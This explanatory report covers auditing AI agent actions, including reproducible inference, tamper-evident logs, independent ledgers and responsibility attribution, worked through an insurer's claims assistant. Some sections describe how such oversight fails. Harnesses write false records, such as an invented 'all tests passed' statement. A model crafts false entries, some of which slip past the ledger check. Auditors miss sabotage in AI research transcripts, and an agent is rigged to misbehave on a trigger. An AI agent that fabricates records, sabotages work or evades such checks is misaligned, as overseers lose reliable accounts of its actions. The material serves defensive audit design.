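Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes varying replies to changes in the number of requests a server processes together. This batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment, and the GPU's software divides up the additions differently for different sizes. The paper disputes the common explanation that replies vary because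 GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, since a server that processes exactly the same batch twice normally gets exactly the same results.

The prefix cache can also change the order in which values are added. Suppose the software sums values in blocks of 32 tokens and a prompt has 128 tokens. Without a cache, it needs four blocks. If 80 of the tokens come from the cache and the software handles them separately, it needs three blocks for those and two for the other 48, and adding five partial sums can produce a different rounding error than adding four.

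The number and version of the GPUs can also change replies significantly, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, because a small early difference can make the rest of the chain diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the variation with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common reply appeared 78 times. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

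Thinking Machines Lab solved this by making the software add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The solution includes a change to attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. GPU software often splits a long text into equal parts, and the number of parts varies with the load. A text of 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250. The new method uses a fixed part size, so the same text always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232. With this software, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new software, and 42 seconds after the team improved the attention step.

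### What deterministic serving costs

vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, now offer modes based on this idea, but the cost can be high. *CoRun* (2026) found that the necessary operations reduced the number of tokens a server could produce per second by up to 74 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) tested 11 simultaneous requests of which only one needed a reproducible reply. The whole batch had to use the slower software, and output fell by 56 per cent. A provider that offered the insurer reproducible replies on shared replicas would therefore slow down its other customers.

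Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, made deterministic serving much faster. They noticed that many fast GPU routines always add a request's numbers in the same order, and that results vary because the serving program switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system fixes the choice of routines in advance, tuned for the expected traffic. In tests with two models on four GPUs, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, while existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The developers made these measurements themselves. Settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic took up to 4.17 times as long as the right ones.

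In their tests with standard settings, a change in load alone altered the final answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems for one model and 16 for the other. It changed the wording far more often, in 790 and 484 cases. Deciding whether a policy covers a carpet is a different task, so the share of affected claims could be higher or lower.

A mode labelled "deterministic" may not reproduce every result. Qin and colleagues tested two deterministic configurations each of vLLM and SGLang. Three of the four passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some tests in every category with Gemma 3 4B. Each failed between one and five of the 14 tests that compared results with and without a cached prefix. Xin and colleagues found no such failures with the two models they served. The provider therefore has to test its own combination of model, software and hardware. Qin and colleagues' own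 engine passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs on only one GPU and is slower than the standard modes.

For an exact replay, the log must include the prompt's token numbers, the seed, the sampling settings and the replica's identity hash. If the provider uses a system like that of Xin and colleagues, that hash also has to cover the fixed settings. Exact replay then works only on the same kind of deployment, so the provider has to keep suitable hardware and the old software available.

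### Checks that tolerate rounding

Many providers will continue to use standard settings, and an outside auditor may have different GPUs, so numerical checks allow for small differences and look for larger ones. The auditor gives the model the prompt and the recorded reply together and examines what it computes at each position. The auditor doesn't generate the reply again because, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out, a single different token can make everything after it diverge. The model can also process all the recorded tokens in parallel, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast as generating them.

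In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) compare large values from inside the model, because rounding affects these less than small ones. While the model writes a reply, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the last layer every 32 tokens, compressed to 258 bytes. A reply of 320 tokens adds about 2.6 kilobytes to the log. The auditor recomputes the values and compares them with the saved ones. Each value has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

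| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different GPUs or attention software | At most 28 |
| Same model, secretly altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes. That result is probably optimistic because they chose the thresholds after looking at errors from the same experiments. They acknowledge that small edits to a prompt or slight further training would be harder to detect, and that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model gave similar values.

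Karvonen and colleagues' main method needs only the tokens and the seed. In a common way of sampling, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. With the same seed, the auditor gets the same random numbers. For each position, she calculates

gap = highest total in her calculation − total of the recorded token.

Suppose her totals are 12.31 for "400" and 12.30 for "300". If the record contains "300", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the total for "300" were 9 instead, the gap would be 3.31, and rounding would be very unlikely to explain it. She averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range for correctly configured servers.

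| Deviation from the promised configuration | Tokens needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| Weights stored with 4 bits, or wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| Prefix cache stored with 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand on matching hardware; unreliable for one of three models on mixed hardware |

These figures come from tests that focused on false-alarm rates of up to 1 per cent. With about 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit weights from correct ones with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An insurer that checked 100 batches of replies a day at a 1 per cent rate could still expect one false alarm daily.

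A reply that orders a payment may have only 100 tokens, so the auditor has to combine between 3 and 50 such replies to detect most of these deviations. The result then describes the configuration over a period and doesn't show what happened in the carpet claim. During a rolling update, she also has to group the replies by replica, or she will average over two versions. A second method by Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens, but it requires the provider to save compressed internal values, as Ong and colleagues' method does.

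Both methods require the weights, so for a closed model only the provider, or someone with its permission, can run them. Without the provider's help, a customer can only use statistical tests to look for an undisclosed change of model, according to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026). *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is meant to let anyone verify a reply from a closed model on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

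### What a match or a mismatch means

If a replay using the logged prompt, model and settings reproduces a long reply exactly, the log is very unlikely to be wrong about anything that would have changed the text. The match can't rule out an error that didn't affect the text, such as naming replica A when an identical replica B answered.

A match is weaker evidence that the exchange took place. Someone could invent a prompt, run it through the real model a month later and log the result, and the replay would match. *FlashProve-Next* argues that recomputing a valid record afterwards takes at least as much computation as doing the work honestly. That removes the incentive to cheat on millions of requests, but faking one disputed claim takes very little. Checks of internal values alone are weaker still. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, calculate the model's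 internal values for it and get a perfect score.

A match also doesn't show that the reply was right. Qin and colleagues note that an engine that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic.

The length of the reply also affects how to interpret a match or mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of tokens matched between a correct provider and the checker, and that often more than 95 per cent still matched when the provider had a minor misconfiguration. Suppose the rates are exactly 98 and 95 per cent and each token is independent. A 20-token reply would then match completely in 67 per cent of cases with the correct configuration and 36 per cent with the faulty one, so a match would hardly distinguish them. A 300-token reply from the correct configuration would match completely only about once in 400 attempts, so a mismatch in a long reply is normal without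 deterministic serving.

An investigator who finds a mismatch can narrow down the cause in four steps:

1. Compare the hashes of the prompt, model and settings with those in the log, in case the replay used the wrong inputs.
2. Repeat the replay with different batch sizes, and with and without a cached prefix. If the logged reply appears, ordinary variation is enough to explain it.
3. Run the logged reply through the model and measure the gap at the first token that differs.
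4. If the gap is large, try other versions, adapters, seeds and levels of quantisation that the provider had in use.

If the first difference is between "400" and "300" and the gap is close to zero, the model was about equally likely to produce either amount, and the number of other customers online may have determined the payment. If the gap is large and none of the alternatives fits, somebody may have altered the log, the provider may have added hidden instructions to the prompt, or the serving software may have had a fault. The replay can't distinguish between these explanations.

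The fourth step can sometimes identify which version produced a reply during a rolling update. The investigator runs the logged reply through the old and new weights. If the gaps are near zero with the old weights and large with the new ones, the old version probably produced the reply. If the update was small or the reply was short, both versions may fit equally well, in which case she has to record the version as unknown.

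## Protecting the record and checking that it is complete

If a replay of the carpet claim doesn't match the log, somebody may have altered the log. The insurer can guard against this by sealing the log as the harness writes it. To find entries that were false from the start or events that were never logged, an auditor also has to compare the log with a second account of the same events.

### Hash chains and signatures

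A hash chain ties each log entry to all the entries before it. The hash stored with entry *i* is

*C*ᵢ = H(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ),

where *X*ᵢ is the text of the entry, *C*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, and ‖ means joining the two. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash.

The harness log for the carpet claim has five entries, and the fourth is the order for 400 euros. If someone later changes 400 to 300, an auditor who recalculates the hashes from the beginning will find that the first three match and the fourth doesn't. If the person also replaced the fourth hash, the fifth won't match instead, because the harness calculated it from the original fourth hash.

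*aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation service for AI agents, also gives each entry a sequence number. Its checking program can then report whether an entry is missing, a link is broken or the text of an entry has changed. The text of each entry needs a fixed format before it is hashed. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, warns that two systems may otherwise hash different bytes for the same event, for instance because they store its fields in different orders.

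A hash chain on its own has two weaknesses. Anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, which takes a computer seconds even for a million entries. They can also cut entries off the end, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI-driven genome design, acknowledges both problems in its log. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents an intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key from recalculating the hashes. To detect a rewrite by the log's administrator, somebody else has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries.

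A digital signature shows whose private key was used to sign that latest hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. Since the fifth hash depends on all five entries, one signature covers the whole log. If the insurer sends the signed hash to the payment firm, the insurer can't later present a different five-entry log without contradicting its own signature. An intruder who finds the private key on the harness's machine can sign a rewritten log, so the key should be kept on another machine.

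### Hash trees

To check one entry against the latest hash of a chain, an auditor needs the hashes of all the entries after it. With a hash tree, the auditor needs far fewer hashes. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, illustrates a tree with four records. The software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair hashes together. The final hash is called the tree head, and a change to any record changes it.

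To prove that entry 3 is in such a log, the insurer gives the auditor the entry, the hash of entry 4 and the hash of the pair 1–2. The auditor then takes three steps:

1. Hash entry 3.
2. Combine the result with the hash of entry 4 to get the hash of the pair 3–4.
3. Combine that with the hash of the pair 1–2, and compare the result with the signed tree head.

In a log of four entries, the proof contains two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that one event belongs to a log of a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a hash chain, the auditor would need half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

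*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a hash tree for logs kept by an untrusted party. Its self-contained proofs include the path to the newest entry, which can as much as double the number of hashes they need. In a test log of 80 million events, a proof took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The program logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing.

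An auditor can also use the tree to check that a growing log still contains its old entries unchanged. Suppose the log had three entries at noon and has seven an hour later. The insurer sends the auditor five hashes: the pair 1–2, entry 3, entry 4, the pair 5–6 and entry 7. The auditor recalculates the noon head from the first two hashes and the current head from all five. If both match the signed heads, nobody has changed the first three entries since noon.

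Crosby and Wallach also describe searches that come with a proof that the log's keeper has left out no results. For the claims assistant, each branch of the tree could be labelled with the largest payment beneath it, and the hashes would cover the labels. A regulator who asks for all payments above 300 euros could then check that the insurer skipped only branches with no payments above that amount. The list would still omit any payment that nobody logged.

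These protections work only if someone checks the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the log's keeper knows that nobody will audit a particular tree head, it can alter the entries under that head without being caught. In their design, a client that submits an event receives a signed head and immediately passes it to an auditor. For the insurer, the clients would be the harness and the gateway, and at least one auditor would have to be honest.

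### Anchoring

Anchoring means depositing the latest hash with someone who doesn't control the log, such as a timestamping service or a public blockchain. If the insurer anchors the harness log at 12:10 and the log still matches the anchored hash a year later, every entry in it existed by 12:10 in its present form.

The anchor doesn't show when an event happened. The payment order left the harness at 12:00:02, but the harness could have made up the entry at 12:09 and given it any timestamp. Two anchors show that the insurer added the entries between them during that interval, but the events could be older. Sometimes an entry's content shows the earliest time it could have been written. For example, if the last entry includes a reference number that the payment firm created at 12:00:06, the entry can't have been written before then.

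Brömme notes that an anchor also can't show what caused an event or whether the logging program recorded it faithfully. A compromised program could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. When several agents anchor their entries separately, the order on the blockchain may depend on fees and network delays, so it may not match the order of events. The harness should therefore number and chain its entries before anchoring them.

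*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines all these methods and measures the overhead. Its recorder turns each agent action into an event with eight fields, including the proposed action, the policy check, the human approval and the effect. It chains the events and builds a hash tree over every 100 of them. It then hashes each tree head together with the previous batch's result and puts the resulting 32 bytes on a public blockchain. Deleting a batch leaves a visible break between the batches before and after it.

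| Measure | Plain log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Anchoring 100,000 events | None | $2.30 |

About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the recorder had to sign the anchor. The recorder could do this in the background. If the claims assistant logged ten events for each of 10,000 claims a day, the anchors would cost about $2.30 a day on a low-cost network that settles on Ethereum. The $2.30 is a projection from measured transactions and assumed fees. On Ethereum itself, the same anchors would cost $6,885.

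Smaller batches cost more but leave an intruder less time to rewrite entries that the insurer hasn't anchored yet. At one event a second, batches of 100 leave at most 100 seconds of entries unprotected. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds and cost $22.95 per 100,000 events.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone detected nine out of ten, missing the change to the last event, which no later hash covers. With the tree added, the recorder detected all of them. Only the anchor exposed a second version of the log with a different ending.

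They used mostly synthetic events and didn't compare the blockchain with other kinds of anchor. They think a chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or shared public log may be cheaper for firms that can agree on one beforehand. A blockchain is mainly useful when the parties have not agreed on such a service or log.

The recorder protects the events that reach it, but it is explicitly not meant to guarantee completeness. An action that bypasses it leaves no gap in the chain to show that it is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls in a trusted execution environment, so that outsiders could verify that the gateway was running the published software, but they haven't built this.

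### A valid seal on a false record

Dai and colleagues found that none of the sixteen frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the program itself wrote, in one case with its own checksum. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each one. A model from another vendor gave the same judgement on fifteen frameworks and gave partial credit on the other, where the first model had given none. Human reviewers checked a sample of the audit's other findings but not this one.

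A hash chain does not detect false records written by the harness that calculates it. Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a harness for programming tasks, and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a statement the model had never made, that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain check because the harness had calculated the chain from the false text.

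Readers did little better. The researchers took 115 records and made one careful change to a copy of each by removing a message, altering one or adding one that was never sent. They then asked readers whether each record had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
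| Human readers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two out of five genuine records as suspect. Missing replies were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude expressed doubt about 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also about 5 of 13 genuine ones. DeepSeek expressed doubt about 8 of the 14, and about 11 of 14 genuine ones. Both did much better with the invented statement about the tests, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the statement as the agent's own report every time.

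*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test in which human auditors read complete transcripts of research projects. The auditors scored 0.59 at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones, where guessing scores 0.5, and fully identified the sabotage in only 17 per cent of cases.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. Across SWE-agent's 28 runs with one vendor's model, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls are missing from the saved records. The harness rejected 21 because the model had sent several calls at once and 14 because a call contained an argument the harness didn't accept. The other two are unexplained. The harness included the rejections in its next request to the model, so the model received information that the record lacks.

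### Comparing two accounts

Any harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so an outside program can watch both points. Dai and colleagues call such a program a second writer, and its log a ledger. For the claims assistant, the environment includes the document index and the payment server. Their method comes down to five steps:

1. Route every model call through a proxy, a program that passes messages on and logs each request and reply. At the environment, log every program that starts, its exit code (a number that indicates success or failure) and every file that changes.
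2. Keep the ledger where the harness can't alter it. The harness needs separate credentials and a network whose only exit is the proxy. Chain the ledger's rows and have a public service timestamp the latest hash.
3. Before seeing any record, write rules for dividing it into messages, tool calls and results. List the text that the harness may legitimately add by itself.
4. Look for each item of the ledger in the record. A missing item is an omission.
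5. Look for each item of the record in the ledger. An item without a counterpart is a fabrication or an altered message.

Financial auditors make a similar distinction. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes two tests from an auditing standard. The occurrence test checks whether the recorded events happened, and the completeness test checks whether every event was recorded. Step 4 tests completeness and step 5 tests occurrence.

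The exemptions in step 3 should depend on an item's position in the record, not on its wording. An early draft of the rules for aider exempted any passage containing certain error messages. The researchers replaced it because a forger could have included those messages in a false entry.

A program should make the comparison. When Dai and colleagues gave their model readers the ledger along with the record, how often the readers named the fault changed by at most two percentage points in the main set of runs. The researchers did not test whether the ledger helped those readers find alterations.

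### One missing reply

Suppose the insurer puts a proxy between its harness and the model provider, and the proxy numbers the model's replies. For the carpet claim, the model's first reply contains a tool call to search the document index. The second contains two calls, one to request a handler's approval and one to order the payment. The harness accepts only one call at a time, so it discards the second reply and queries the model again. The third reply contains only the payment order.

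| Second writer's ledger | Harness record |
|---|---|
| Reply 1: search the index for "water damage" | Entry 1: search the index for "water damage" |
| Reply 2: request approval; pay 400 euros | Missing |
| Reply 3: pay 400 euros | Entry 2: pay 400 euros |
| Payment server receives order for 400 euros | Entry 3: order for 400 euros sent |

Someone reading only the harness record would conclude that the model never asked for approval. The record's hash chain is valid, and its entry numbers run from 1 to 3 without a gap because the harness assigns a number only when it writes an entry.

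Reply 2 is in the ledger but missing from the record. Every entry in the record has a counterpart in the ledger, so the harness added no spurious entries. The investigator can now look for the fault in the rule that discarded the reply. With the harness record alone, the investigator would have suspected the model.

The insurer can make such gaps easier to spot by having the harness copy the proxy's number for each reply into the record. The record would then contain replies 1 and 3, and even a reader without the ledger would know that reply 2 was missing. This works only if the harness copies the numbers unaltered. It also fails if the last reply is missing, so the proxy should record the total number of replies when the claim closes.

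### How well the comparison works

Dai and colleagues first tested the method on the 28 false aider records, and it found every omission and invention. Later tests were closer to a real audit because the program saw one unfamiliar record at a time, without the original for comparison.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records from a second model, five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
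| Records from a third model, three formats, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two further formats, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the first row makes the program look more accurate than it is, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115. Most of these flags came from the final tool result of a run, which the harness records but never sends back to the model.

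The second test is stronger evidence because the researchers fixed every rule before the first run. The comparison reported missing items in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped. The rules were also strict enough to detect a mismatch, since the program flagged all 199 unaltered records that the researchers compared with the ledger of a run on a different task.

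A sample of 140 records with no false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent, which would mean 200 false alarms a day for an insurer with 10,000 claims a day. The insurer should therefore try the rules on its own records before relying on them.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add 100 false items that the comparison would miss. The program caught all 65 items that were new, but it passed the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the run, because those sentences did occur in the ledger. In the claims assistant, someone could copy a genuine "pay 400 euros" to make one order look like two. A stricter version of the program lets each item in the ledger match only one item in the record. After a one-line repair, this version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one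 harness.

The overhead was modest. The proxy delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, but in practice it took up 2.78 times as much. This was because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

### What the ledger can miss

The proxy logs what the harness sends to the model, which may be false. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing the output of a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The proxy's ledger then contained the same false result as the record. The test program's exit code, logged by the second writer at the environment, exposed all 11 false results, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

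The same could happen with a policy limit. If the document index returned a limit of 300 euros and the harness passed on 500, the harness record and the proxy's ledger would both show 500. The insurer would need the index's own log to find the error. An exit code shows only whether a program succeeded, so it would not reveal the changed figure.

The search for fabrications also leaves out the prompts that the harness writes, so it would miss a false customer message in the record. The gateway receives customers' messages before the harness does. If the gateway logs a hash of each message, the insurer can check the customers' messages as well.

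The most serious limit is that an operator who runs both the harness and the proxy, such as an insurer, could alter the record and the ledger to match. The model provider's stored copies of the model calls offer a further check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in their main test with fixed rules, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72 and 74 per cent of the calls.

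All these results come from five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each. The experiments had only one operator, so they don't show how the method would work between an insurer, a provider and a payment firm whose logs use different formats.

### Drawing a conclusion from the comparison

Suppose the insurer claims that a person approved every payment above 300 euros in March. Zhao argues that an auditor can check such a claim only if four things are fixed in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

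One proven violation disproves the claim, even if other records are missing. If the payment server's log contains a payment of 400 euros with no matching entry in the approval log, the insurer broke its rule, as long as the approval log is complete for the period when someone could have approved the payment. If the insurer lost an hour of that log, the auditor can't judge payments whose approval might have been recorded in that hour.

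Supporting the claim takes much more evidence. The auditor needs an independent record from a system that every payment had to pass through. For each payment above 300 euros in that record, the auditor must find a valid approval that came before the payment and matches its amount and recipient. In Zhao's constructed example of an agent that sends emails, a click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window doesn't count as a valid approval, because the firm's policy requires a permission from a separate authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment.

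The payment server's log can serve as the independent record for the claims assistant if the assistant has no other way to move money. The auditor has to confirm this from the insurer's network settings and bank accounts, because a payment that bypassed the server would be missing from its log and might also be missing from the harness record.

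## What can be proved when different parties run the components

The insurer can check its harness against a second writer because it controls the machines and the network around the harness. It has no such control over the provider's replicas or the payment firm's server, and those firms can't inspect the insurer's machines either. For the carpet claim, each firm has these powers over the evidence:

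| Firm | Can see | Can sign | Can withhold | Can alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | The customer's letter, its own policies, the prompts it sends, the replies and confirmations it gets back | Prompts, payment orders, receipts for replies | Harness log, approvals, the letter | The prompt before it leaves, its own log |
| Model provider | The prompt, the replica and version that answered, the prefix cache | Replies, the replica's identity hash | Weights, request log, cache contents | The model behind the name, hidden instructions, its own log |
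| Payment firm | Payment orders, balances, its dealings with the bank | Receipts for orders, confirmations | Its log, the bank's messages | The amount it pays, its own log |

No firm sees the whole path from the letter to the bank transfer. Each can rewrite its own log or claim that a message never arrived. Signatures prevent most of this if the firms exchange them as part of ordinary business. Once a dispute begins, a firm has little reason to sign anything that might count against it.

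### Signed messages and receipts

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed such an exchange for networks whose operators may not trust one another. Every component has a private key and keeps its log as a hash chain. It also has witnesses, which are other participants that check its log. For the payment order, the method works like this:

1. The harness logs the order as entry 4 and calculates the new hash. It signs the entry number and the hash, and sends the signature and the previous hash along with the order.
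2. The payment server recalculates the hash from what it has received and checks the signature. If the signature is invalid, it discards the order.
3. The server logs the order's arrival, including the harness's signature, and returns a receipt with a signed hash of its own log.
4. The harness checks the receipt and keeps it. If no valid receipt arrives, it asks the server's witnesses to demand one.
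5. Each side forwards the signed hashes it has collected to the other side's witnesses.
6. From time to time, a witness asks the server for all entries between the oldest and newest signed hashes. It checks that they form a single chain that includes every other signed hash it holds.
7. The witness runs the logged inputs through its own copy of the server's software and compares the outputs with the log.

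After step 4, each firm can prove that the other logged the exchange. The payment firm can't invent an order, because its entry for the order's arrival must contain the harness's signature. It can't drop an earlier entry either, because a signed hash covers all the entries before it.

The entry for the arrival also contains the harness's entry number. An investigator can use these pairs of numbers to choose matching positions in the two logs and get a consistent cut, even if nobody took a snapshot at the time.

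### What witnesses can conclude

A witness exposes a component when it has proof of misconduct that anyone can check, such as a log that doesn't match a signed hash. The witness suspects a component that fails to answer, and withdraws the suspicion when the answer arrives.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is that if a component breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest component, the witnesses eventually expose a faulty party or suspect it permanently. That party may be an accomplice that passed on the effects rather than the component that started it. The second is that no honest component ever exposes another honest component or suspects it permanently.

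The first guarantee depends on honest witnesses, but the second does not, because any honest component can check the evidence itself and a suspected component can clear itself by answering. If up to 100 of a network's 1,000 components may be faulty, each component needs 100 witnesses to be certain that at least one is honest. By the paper's formula, six are enough if the operators accept a 1-in-1,000 chance that some component has only faulty witnesses. The claims assistant has just seven components, so the overhead of witnessing is a minor concern. It is harder to find a witness with no interest in the outcome. The three firms could check one another, but an outside auditor would be a better choice.

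Step 7 is difficult to apply to a language model because it requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and each witness needs a copy. Sorokin considers shared code a problem when components belong to different organisations, and few providers would give their weights to an insurer. However, the design allows operators to leave part of a system outside the check. The insurer's witnesses could treat the model's reply as an outside input, signed by the provider, and check only whether the harness handled it correctly.

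The witnesses would then be unable to tell whether the reply was right. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Other components can't detect the error without a second source. A replay also misses faults in the software itself. If the harness has a bug that doubles every payment, the witness's copy has the same bug, and the outputs match.

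### Two versions of one log

A firm can also keep two logs and show each to a different reader, which is called equivocation. For example, the payment firm might show the insurer a log in which it paid the 400 euros, and show a regulator one in which it rejected the order.

| Entry | Version for the insurer | Version for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order for 400 euros arrives | Order for 400 euros arrives |
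| 2 | Server pays 400 euros | Server rejects the order |
| 3 | Server sends confirmation | Server sends rejection |
| Signed head | Entry 3, hash `a41f…` | Entry 3, hash `7c09…` |

Each version is a valid hash chain with a valid signature, so neither reader can find anything wrong alone. If they compare the signed heads, they will see that the same firm signed two different hashes for entry 3, which an honest server never does. The two heads prove the equivocation, so the readers don't have to show each other the logs.

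If the insurer holds the head for entry 3 and the regulator holds the head for entry 5, the hashes will differ even if the payment firm is honest. The insurer and regulator then ask for entries 4 and 5, or for the corresponding proof from a hash tree. The firm can connect the two heads only if it kept a single log.

SUNDR, a 2004 file system for untrusted servers, relies on the same kind of comparison. Once a server has shown two users different histories, it can't pass an update from one to the other without revealing the split. Certificate Transparency uses signed tree heads for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. A dishonest operator could still show one browser a false version of the log, so readers need to exchange the heads they have received.

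For the claims assistant, a daily email between the insurer and the regulator could be enough, provided the payment firm can't intercept it. If the payment firm anchors its heads in a public place, each reader can compare its own head with the public one. The comparison doesn't show which version is true, so the readers need the bank's statement to find out whether the money moved.

Equivocation can involve two separate entries as well as two versions of one entry. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a server with 10 units of storage grants 5 to one client and 8 to another while the first still holds its share. Each grant looks correct to the client that receives it, so showing that the server broke the rules requires both grants.

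### From a signed record to a responsible party

Even if the firms agree on every event and the order of events, they may disagree about who caused the overpayment. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) tries to calculate responsibility from a signed record.

Their method adds two fields to each signed message, one for the earlier messages it responds to and one for the effect its author intends. The payment order would cite the model's reply and state that the policyholder should receive 400 euros. A recorder collects the messages, seals them in batches with a hash tree and gives every firm the same tree head. An auditor then separates the messages that pass all checks from those that are suspect or missing, and bases the findings only on the first group.

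Suppose the outcome to explain is "the assistant paid more than 300 euros without approval". The auditor discards messages whose effects never contributed to it. For the others, the auditor reruns the events with a message removed, or with a missing action supplied, and checks whether the outcome still occurs. The responsibility score is

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|),

where *X* is a smallest set of messages or omissions whose change prevents the outcome, and *W* is the set of others that the auditor has to hold fixed for the test. Each firm gets the highest score of any set that includes one of its own messages or omissions.

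The payment would not have gone out unapproved if the harness had waited for approval or if the model had proposed only 300 euros. Either change alone would have prevented this, so the harness's omission and the model's tool call each score 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1. If two programs had each sent an order large enough to cause the same overpayment, the auditor would have to remove both orders to avoid it, and each order would score 1/2.

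Du and Chen call a party with a high score culpable only if it also broke a duty that the firms registered beforehand. If the harness had a duty to obtain approval and the model had none, the insurer is culpable and the provider is merely involved. A different list of duties could reverse that result. When Du and Chen kept the facts and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases, so the firms have to agree on the list before anything goes wrong.

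The paper's proofs assume that the auditor can rerun the system exactly, that components influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. Under these assumptions, forged entries, deletions and malicious insiders can't make a party culpable if it fulfilled its duties. Deleting evidence doesn't clear anyone either. It turns the score into a range and leaves a list of the missing messages and their authors.

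Insiders can still make an innocent party a real cause of the harm. For example, an attacker could program an agent to misbehave only when a message from the victim is present. In 600 simulated incidents of this kind, the victim's score rose to 1 every time, but the method never found the victim culpable and always identified the attacker.

Du and Chen also prove a limit of the method. If honest mistakes happen, no test of conduct based only on the record can both clear everyone who fulfilled their duties and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm.

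| Test | *Audita* | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Error in assigning responsibility, agents solving school maths problems | 0.159 | 0.589 for a language model as judge; 0.223 for the best other method |
| Share of simulated accidents without a culprit in which the method blamed somebody | 0% of 300 | 100% of runs for language models as judges |
| Error after an attacker added forged entries | 0.000 | 0.365 with an unsigned copy of the record |
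| Correct agent named in 184 existing logs, without reruns | 40.8% | 41.3 to 51.1% for language models as judges |

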